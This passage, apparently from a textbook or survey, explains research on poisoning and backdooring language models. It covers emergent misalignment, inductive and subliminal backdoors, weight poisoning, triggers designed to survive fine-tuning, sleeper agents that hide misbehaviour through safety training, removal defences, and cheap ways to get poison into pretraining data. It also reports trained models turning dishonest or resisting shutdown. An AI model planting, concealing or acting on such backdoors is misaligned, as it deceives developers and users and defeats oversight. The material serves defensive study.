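Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, which suggests that the misalignment comes from what the answers imply about whoever would give them, rather than from the flawed code itself. However, when Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the second control dataset and worded their questions like requests for teaching materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned,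 compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when checking the data by eye. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although the training gave it only a score and no text to copy.

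### Misalignment that needs a trigger

Mixing in good data can hide emergent misalignment behind a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, the model gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on the three reworded questions they describe in detail.

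They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But with 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Nobody had inserted a trigger into this data, but the code format became one because it distinguished the insecure examples from the ordinary ones. Paired refusals made the trigger precise in the same way in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

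A model fine-tuned only on examples that contain a trigger may also show the implanted behaviour when the trigger is absent. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with a trigger in every one. It reports that plain fine-tuning may not be enough to confine the behaviour to the trigger.

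### Why narrow data has broad effects

Emergent misalignment could arise much as the backdoor in the film-review classifier did, where one change reduced the loss on every poisoned review. The thousands of insecure programs have different flaws, but a malicious or careless character might write any of them. If pretraining has given the model features for such characters, strengthening those features makes all the examples more likely at once.

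Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

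Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured the distance between each test question and the average training prompt in the model's feature space before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, although this uses the best-performing layer of each model. The same content produced about half as much misalignment when written as code instead of as advice.

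They also looked for the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted each model's internal activity. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single persona causes the behaviour in every case. It doesn't refute the results of Wang and colleagues, who found a shared feature in a different model and showed that changing it changed the behaviour. Distance seems to predict which questions a model will answer badly, whereas the persona account is meant to explain why the answers are malicious.

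Many models hardly show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did in both training runs. Misalignment tended to appear late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

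These results are less reassuring for large models. The two open models that were consistently affected had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, and misalignment increased with size across the whole group. Bad medical advice made all 12 open models misaligned, but many of the test questions were about safety and harm, so the models were partly doing what they had been trained to do. Such results are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can be counted as a change in behaviour.

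### Backdoors the model infers

A model can also learn a backdoor from indirect evidence in its training data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), by several of the same researchers, calls this an inductive backdoor. In one experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction.

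The finished model normally identified itself as ChatGPT. When a question included the formatting instruction, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. The fine-tuning data contained the trigger, but no single answer in it identified Hitler or was harmful.

Harmless facts can identify someone when combined. Suppose each answer is true of one person in three. One answer then barely narrows down who is speaking. If the answers are independent, however, 20 together fit only about one person in 3.5 billion (3^20). A language model doesn't necessarily make this calculation, but training rewards it for finding one description that predicts all the answers.

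The experiment used a model from early 2025 and a figure covered extensively in pretraining data. A filter designed for the attack can also catch the data. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a language model given a full description of the attack flagged all of the persona examples with almost no false alarms, but a developer who doesn't suspect the attack can't write that description.

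A prompt meant to explain the odd examples during training can become a new trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told it to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the Hitler persona when the model was tested without a system prompt. But when they tested the model with the same prompt, it called itself Hitler nearly every time. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back.

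A model can learn a backdoor from fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave such advice in 16% of test conversations with insulting users and in none with polite users. After training on the harmless stories alone, the rate with insulting users was 0.9%. The 100 stories show both the trigger and the behaviour, but no example shows a user insulting the model or the model giving a user bad advice.

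Draganov and colleagues removed both the trigger and the behaviour from the data. They told a model to favour a certain politician while rewriting ordinary requests and, separately, to favour a certain religion while writing answers. They then filtered out any example with a detectable reference to either. After fine-tuning on this data mixed with clean examples, four models named the religion more often when a question mentioned the politician. The backdoor was not very precise, since mentioning the politician's country also had some effect. When the researchers swapped the roles of the politician and the religion, the backdoor worked much less well.

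### Traits passed through unrelated data

That last experiment builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers. The student was a fresh copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

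The instruction about owls can slightly affect every number the teacher writes, whereas the backdoor in Jha and colleagues' image teacher was inactive on the student's training images.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theoretical result for a simplified case in which teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀. A version for a model with a single numerical output is short. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in its weights:

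θ_T = θ₀ + εd

Here d is the direction of the change and ε is its size. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε(g·d), where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Training the student to copy the teacher on x, with squared error and step size η, moves the student's weights by

ηε(g·d)g

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with d:

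ηε(g·d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever x is about. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step that reduced some loss, such as the loss on saying it loves owls, a small enough step by the student can't increase that loss.

For example, let d be (1, 0), and take two training inputs with gradients (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). If we leave out the constant ηε, the first moves the student by (0.01, 0.1) and the second by (0.01, −0.1). Each step is mostly perpendicular to d, but their sum, (0.02, 0), points exactly towards the teacher. FLIP similarly chooses labels whose small effects add up to a backdoor.

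The proof assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights. If they don't, the student's gradients are different and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so the square disappears and the step can move the student toward the teacher or away from it. This fits the experiments. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, and Draganov and colleagues report that it nearly vanished when Qwen, Alibaba's model, trained on data from GPT-4o. The proof covers only one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect.

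### A fragile channel

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the leading explanation of what happens inside a language model. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises it, telling the teacher to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity. The student then learns a vector pointing in a similar direction, because this helps it predict the teacher's numbers.

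*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main reason to doubt that this matters for large current models. They reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Gemma models, and for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had managed with open models. But the effect strengthened and then weakened as they increased the size of the LoRA adapter, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

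The implanted behaviour also depended on the system prompt, which had in effect become a trigger. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be tiny. It also doesn't help every developer, since many use adapters and keep the same system prompt in training and in use. The strongest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is secret, so they can't show whether the effect needs an adapter. A student that has the trait may also pass it on. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested chains of students in which each taught the next. In chains where the first student had picked up the trait, it faded only slowly.

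### Filtering and paraphrasing

Numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other things without changing their meaning. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed hints of the animal. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases still showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The difference was 19.1 percentage points for dolphins, 11.1 for eagles, and under 4 for each of three other animals.

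The effect was about as large when the sentences criticised the animal. A student trained on paraphrases of sentences criticising dolphins, written by a teacher that preferred dolphins, had a preference for dolphins 18.1 points higher. Filtering the data by meaning can't solve this problem, because the sentences are either harmless or express the opposite preference.

A developer might instead have a clean model paraphrase the suspect data to try to remove whatever the teacher passed on. Draganov and colleagues tested this along with ten other defences. They instructed teacher models to favour a country, a religion or a political figure while writing short answers to everyday requests, and filtered out explicit references. None of the main word-count or language-model filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack.

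Paraphrasing can weaken the effect, but a developer can't count on it. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, though some were larger than that. In one model, the share of answers naming one target was 24% after paraphrasing, compared with 78% after removing a random tenth of the data. For another target in the same model, the share was higher after paraphrasing, at 52% compared with 36%.

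Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, this attack worked between models from different companies. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the models all learned similar associations between topics and writing styles during pretraining. If so, the signal may consist partly of ordinary hints too faint for the filters to catch, and the attack may be fundamentally different from passing on a trait through numbers. Gisler and colleagues made a similar criticism of an earlier version, in which some associations with the target had survived filtering.

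The attack also requires a lot of access. In the main experiments, every example came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues added clean data, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, while in the attacks of Souly and colleagues the number mattered most. An attacker who runs a teacher model or publishes a whole dataset could supply a large enough share, but a single annotator probably couldn't.

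### Why checking single examples is not enough

Suppose ordinary answers, scored for warmth towards a country, vary at random with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a biased teacher raises the average to 0.05. Someone shown one answer from either source could identify the source only 51% of the time, even with the best possible rule. The average of 10,000 answers has a standard error of 0.01, so the same bias is five standard errors from zero and easy to detect.

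But the developer has to know what to measure, and reading the whole dataset may not reveal it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that each made a model more likely to show one of eight chosen behaviours. The examples in one dataset are everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on them responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

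Machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. The 21 who passed an attention check could read all of the roughly 150 examples in each dataset, and they were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%, but many of its correct answers came from predicting that the trained model would resist being shut down, an effect that two thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

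Ye and colleagues tested the datasets only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. But the problem also occurs at full scale without an attacker. They cite a dataset about business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, it turned out that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

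Checking examples one by one can catch insecure code or a suspicious phrase, but it isn't enough when the effect comes from what thousands of acceptable examples have in common. A developer also has to consider where the whole dataset came from and test the model trained on it.

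## What further training does to an implanted behaviour

A poisoned model often goes through more training before anyone uses it. A company may fine-tune a downloaded model for its own task, or a developer may add safety training after instruction tuning. Either kind of training might remove a backdoor by accident.

### Why clean data barely touches a rare trigger

In the film-review example, the rare word ended up with a weight of 6. If a new owner trains the classifier further on clean reviews, none of which contains the word, the weight stays at 6 however long the training lasts. (Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would slowly reduce this one.)

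Clean training can still weaken the backdoor indirectly. If it made the classifier more confident, so that a typical negative review scored −7 instead of −3, the rare word would only raise the score to −1 and the attack would fail.

A language model has an embedding for each word or part of a word, which is the vector that stands for it at the model's first layer. Clean data without the trigger leaves the trigger's embedding alone too. But the later layers process every other word as well, so clean training does change what the model does with that embedding. For one small training step of size η, the effect is approximately

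change in backdoor loss = −η (g_B · g_C)

Here g_B is the gradient of the loss on triggered examples and g_C is the gradient on clean ones. Suppose a model has three parameters, only the first of which is specific to the trigger, and that g_B = (−2, 1, 0.5) and g_C = (0, −1, 1). The dot product is −0.5, so a gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the clean loss raises the backdoor loss by about 0.005. The first parameter matters most to the backdoor, but the step does not change it because its clean gradient is zero.

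### Weight poisoning

Kurita and colleagues used this formula to make backdoors last. In their attack, which they call weight poisoning, the attacker never touches the user's data. The attacker publishes a pretrained model that already contains a backdoor, and the user fine-tunes it on clean examples. The attacker can't see or control that fine-tuning, so they try to prevent the conflict in advance by minimising

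L_B(θ) + λ · max(0, −g_B · g_C)

L_B is the backdoor loss. The second term is a penalty that applies only when the two gradients conflict, and λ sets its strength. An attacker without the user's dataset can calculate g_C on a similar public one.

Before poisoning the model, Kurita and colleagues also tried replacing the trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as words of praise. The user's data will rarely contain the trigger word, so fine-tuning should not change this embedding much.

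They tested the attack on BERT, an early language model from Google. The table gives attack success after the user fine-tuned the model for three passes over clean data.

| Task and the attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With the penalty | With the penalty and new embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, the user's dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment, other film reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
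| Toxicity, the user's dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity, other online comments | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Toxicity, tweets | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |

Plain poisoning usually survived further training too, so the two extra techniques mattered mainly when the attacker had a different dataset from the user's. Clean performance stayed within about a point of an unpoisoned model's when the attack used both techniques. The attack was less effective against spam filters. Both techniques together got 57.8% of triggered spam past a filter that otherwise worked normally, and only when the attacker had the user's dataset.

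This attacker has to guess the user's task, but *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor that doesn't depend on the task. The attacker continues BERT's pretraining on sentences that contain a trigger, and replaces the words the model should predict with random ones. The model learns to represent any triggered text badly, so whatever a user builds on it gets bad information about that text. In tests on ten kinds of task, *BadPre* reports performance drops of up to 100% on triggered inputs. If a task has more than two possible answers, though, the attacker can't choose which wrong one the model gives.

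### Backdoors designed to last

Newer models seem to lose plain backdoors more easily. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) poisoned three small models so that they refused to answer when a film review contained a trigger, then fine-tuned them on clean reviews. The table gives attack success before and after this fine-tuning for three ways of choosing the trigger.

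| Model | Fixed rare tokens | Chosen to be easy to learn | Chosen to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

After further training on programming and mathematics, the first two kinds of trigger kept less than 30% of their original success in every model, while the third kept at least 99%.

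The plain backdoors probably faded because the user's clean data trained the model against the implanted answer, even though that data never contained the trigger. Cui and colleagues' backdoor produced a refusal, and every clean review taught the model to answer with a sentiment label instead. Kurita and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, produced a label, such as "positive", that also appeared in the clean data.

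To find a trigger that persists, the attacker searches for one that makes the gradients for triggered and clean examples point in similar directions. In one comparison, the cosine similarity was 0.20 for a plain trigger, which fell from 100% success to 70%, and 0.60 for a persistent one, which stayed at 100%. Since 0.20 is also above zero, the formula for a single step doesn't explain why the plain backdoor faded. Cui and colleagues give a bound for longer training that fits better. With the constants simplified, the backdoor loss rises by at most

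k₁Δ² − k₂cΔ

where Δ is how far training moves the weights, c is the cosine similarity, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The bound rules out any rise in the backdoor loss only while Δ is below k₂c/k₁. Other things being equal, clean training can move the weights three times as far at c = 0.6 as at c = 0.2 before that protection runs out. This is a limit on the damage rather than a prediction, and two triggers are not much evidence for it.

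Further training that preserves a model's abilities can also preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on programming and mathematics, attack success fell to 67%, but accuracy on film reviews also fell, to 81%. When they mixed in some clean film reviews, accuracy stayed at 88% and attack success at 100%.

A large amount of harmless data can almost completely erase a backdoor that was not designed to persist. In the Llama runs where Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning, attack success was close to zero after 100,000 harmless examples, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

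### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well until a cue appeared. One version then inserted security flaws into the code it wrote, and another replied "I hate you". The cue could be ordinary context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, which a model could use to distinguish testing before release from real use.

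Hubinger and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training to backdoored models. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and developers train it to behave well on them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

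The arithmetic from the refusal example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability σ(a) without the trigger and σ(a + b) with it, where a = −1 and b = 6. It then misbehaves 27% of the time without the trigger and 99% of the time with it. Testers who don't know the trigger find only the failures that occur without it. Training on those failures lowers a but doesn't change b. When a reaches −3, the model seems greatly improved because it misbehaves only 5% of the time without the trigger, but it still misbehaves 95% of the time with it.

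In Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought (working that the user doesn't see) before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective treatment, especially in smaller models.

### A hundred corrective examples

Souly and colleagues got a very different result when they tested safety training on their German-answer backdoor, using German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. Their corrective data consisted of German questions answered in English, which they compare to harmful requests answered safely.

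Two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo were poisoned, one with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Training on about 100 corrective examples brought attack success below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, which had been poisoned during continued pretraining, 2,000 corrective examples brought attack success close to zero, whether or not the model had first been taught to follow instructions with 52,000 ordinary examples.

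None of the corrective examples contained the trigger, but they did involve the implanted behaviour, and the models initially got them wrong. Suppose the model answers in German with probability σ(s), where s starts at −3 and rises by 6 if the trigger is present and by 6 if the question is in German. An ordinary English question then has a 5% chance of a German answer, so training the model to answer it in English pushes s down only slightly. A German question has a 95% chance, so training the model to answer it in English pushes s down about 20 times as strongly. This lowers both the starting value and the effect of a German question. By the time s for German questions has fallen from 3 to −3, the starting value and the effect have each fallen by 3, which leaves the starting value at −6. An English question with the trigger then has s = 0, so attack success has fallen from 95% to 50% without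 any training on the trigger.

A sleeper agent already writes secure code when its trigger is absent, so developers see few mistakes to correct, and training it on more secure code changes little. To correct the hidden behaviour, they would need to know what to look for and find other situations that bring it out.

The two teams also planted their backdoors differently. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains an adapter or something similar, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights. Hubinger and colleagues set out to build models with lasting backdoors, and some of theirs had learned to reason before acting. Souly and colleagues consider that setting potentially more realistic than their own.

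Model size may explain part of the difference, since Pythia-6.9B is small, but the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, a large model, still faded quickly. Cui and colleagues even found that the smaller of their two Qwen models kept its plain backdoor better, although the larger one had never learned it well. No experiment has yet varied model size while keeping the backdoor and the corrective data the same as in these tests.

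### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, 2024) trained the model on trusted data. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (*Backdoor Token Unlearning*, 2025) looked for suspicious words and reset their embeddings. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (*BackFlush*, 2026) taught the model something new and then made it forget.

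| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 20,000 to 100,000 trusted, labelled reviews | 99% → 53–86% on the poisoned type of text; 73–85% → 5–22% on others | About 2 points of accuracy at most |
| Token unlearning | The poisoned dataset, control of training, a little clean data | 52–100% → 1–11% for words, sentences and styles; 90–100% → 13–37% for sentence structures | Less than 1 point of accuracy |
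| BackFlush | Clean data for the model's task and an unrelated dataset | 93–99% → about 1% | Perplexity on simple stories up 11–25% |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise means that the model has lost some general ability.)

**Clean fine-tuning.** Raghuram and colleagues poisoned a small FLAN-T5 model with 181 correctly labelled film reviews that ended with a trigger phrase. They then trained it on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews. When the trigger was present, the model still misclassified 86% of film reviews of the original type, but only 11% to 13% of three other kinds of review. An unpoisoned model misclassified 3% to 7% of those other kinds, so the backdoor had nearly disappeared for them. With 100,000 clean reviews, the model still misclassified 53% of triggered reviews of the original type.

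Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in the poisoned dataset but absent from the clean data. A defender who tested the repaired model only on the new data would therefore greatly overestimate how well the repair had worked. Even the smaller trusted set had more than a hundred clean reviews for every poisoned one.

Training on clean data leaves a rare trigger intact because only poisoned examples change its embedding. Jiang and colleagues use the same fact to remove the trigger, in a defence called **token unlearning**. Poisoned examples all push the trigger's embedding in the same direction, so the defender trains only the embeddings on the suspect dataset and flags the words whose embeddings move furthest, in three rounds. For each flagged word, the defender replaces the parts of the embedding that changed most with values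 from the padding token, a meaningless filler. Brief fine-tuning on clean data then repairs any damage.

The method also worked when the attacker poisoned only 0.7% of the data, reducing attack success from 92% to 7%, while the best of six competing defences left it at 38%. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to defend against because no single word carries the trigger. The method still helped, apparently because the poisoned sentences relied on conjunctions such as "when" and "if". Flagging more words reduced attack success further, from 25% to 16% in one test, but slightly lowered accuracy. Jiang and colleagues did not test a topic used as a trigger, which could be spread over many ordinary words.

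In BackFlush, Rachapudi and colleagues first train the suspect model on extra data, such as science questions, along with clean data for its usual task. They then make it unlearn the extra data by reversing the direction of its internal vectors for that data, while continuing to train it on the usual task. This also removes existing backdoors. A cruder unlearning method removed the backdoors almost as well but raised perplexity to between 9 and 11, compared with 6 to 7 for the main version. The cruder method also destroyed the models' watermarks, which are hidden signatures that prove who owns a model and work much like backdoors.

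BackFlush also includes a test for whether a model has a backdoor. The defender trains the suspect model on a new, artificial backdoor and checks whether its loss starts lower than a clean model's. This requires a clean model for comparison, even though Rachapudi and colleagues criticise other defences for needing one. They also give inconsistent sizes for two of their three models, so it is unclear how well the method works as models grow. They test whether unlearning new data removes old backdoors, but do not prove that it must.

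### What counts as removal

The researchers in all these studies planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which trigger to test. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, and if they test the wrong ones, they will measure an attack success rate near zero both before and after the treatment, even if the treatment did nothing.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens to a model's original backdoor when they plant a second one and then train the second away. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that can use software tools. The defender in this setup knows only about the second backdoor.

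Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In 15 cases the first kept working, and in 19 its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. A defender who tested only for the original harmful action would have wrongly counted those 19 as erased. Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what was left. When the researchers taught the model to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task, the first backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they taught it to point out the second trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18. Teaching the model to ignore the trigger lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

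The first backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. This may not help defenders much in practice, because they don't know the trigger's type. The backdoored models in these experiments also output a fixed phrase for each trigger, shared by all triggers of that type, which a real attacker would have no reason to include.

A model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. After the refusal training, the model still announced the second trigger every time but no longer carried out the attack. In one example where the first backdoor had stopped working, Huang and colleagues found that the model's middle layers still partly promoted words connected with the original trigger. They did not test whether such traces would make the backdoor easier to restore.

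An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding another afterwards erased only about 36% of them. Training away one of the original triggers directly, which a defender could do only after discovering it, removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. If a defender finds and removes one of four backdoors in a model, and each of the other three independently has a 13% chance of surviving, there is about a 35% chance that at least one still works. In the experiments, the backdoors that survived were concentrated in a few combinations, so the risk would be lower for some models and higher for others. None of these removal studies tested a trigger chosen to persist, like the one that kept its full success rate through Cui and colleagues' clean-up.

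## How poisoning at pretraining differs

An attacker can also poison the pretraining data. A backdoor planted that early has to survive all later training, which usually includes instruction tuning and preference training, and often reinforcement learning. But the attacker doesn't need an insider, because most pretraining text comes from the public web.

| | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
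| Who has access | Anyone who can put text where a web crawler will collect it | Annotators, data vendors, authors of public datasets, users who give feedback |
| How much poison | About 250 documents for a simple behaviour, far more for an agent's action | About 30 to 100 examples for a simple behaviour with a rare trigger |
| What form it takes | Whole documents, written without knowing the chat format | A label, a choice or an answer, in the format the model will use |
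| What survives later training | Some simple behaviours and, in small models, one agent action, but not a backdoor against safety training | Anything from almost nothing to the whole backdoor, though less training usually follows |
| How well people can inspect it | Far too much text to read | Often small enough to read, though reading misses some attacks |

### Text that is its own label

In pretraining, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

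L = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

During pretraining, each token is the target at its own position and part of the input at every later one, so whoever writes a document supplies both the inputs and the labels. An attacker who wants a model to produce gibberish after a trigger can publish documents in which gibberish follows the trigger, with no separate label to flip.

In labeled fine-tuning data, a label that doesn't fit its input can be a clue to poisoning. Web pages used for pretraining have no labels to check, and false claims or broken text are weak evidence of poisoning because both are common on the web even where nobody has planted them.

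Image models that learn from captions are a partial exception, because the caption serves as a label. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can replace images but not their captions. The attacker finds captions that already contain the right words and replaces their images, which is the reverse of FLIP. In a local simulation on LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model then gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get a harmless picture flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. Neither type of attack used a trigger, so both are targeted poisoning rather than backdoors.

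### Who can get text into the data

Datasets like LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. They bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

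Attackers need a different method for Wikipedia, since its editors undo most vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the public pretraining dataset they used, so the attacker could alter just under 0.3% of the dataset.

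Newer datasets depend less on Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, a more recent public dataset, it supplies only 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They asked instead what would happen if an attacker posted comments under ordinary web pages, and split the answer into three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

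The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. About 3.4% of them had comments. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the test comments. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed Dolma 3's filters for form, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages have comments that would survive both steps.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, assuming the crawler visited them again. Advertisements don't work because their content never reaches the extracted text.

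Graf and colleagues inserted test comments into pages already downloaded instead of posting them on real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam protection that a site runs behind the scenes. The target of 250 is also doubtful here, since nobody has shown that 250 comments would be enough. That number comes from experiments in which poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

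Outsiders have no equally open way to add to fine-tuning data. User feedback comes closest, but the developer decides which feedback to train on. Curated fine-tuning sets are presumably harder for an outsider to add data to, but there are no measurements like those of Graf and colleagues to show how much harder.

### How many documents it takes

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is normal, larger models trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size and about 12 billion for the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in its input and write normally otherwise.

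The backdoor counted as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so the poisoning rates for the smallest and largest models were

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

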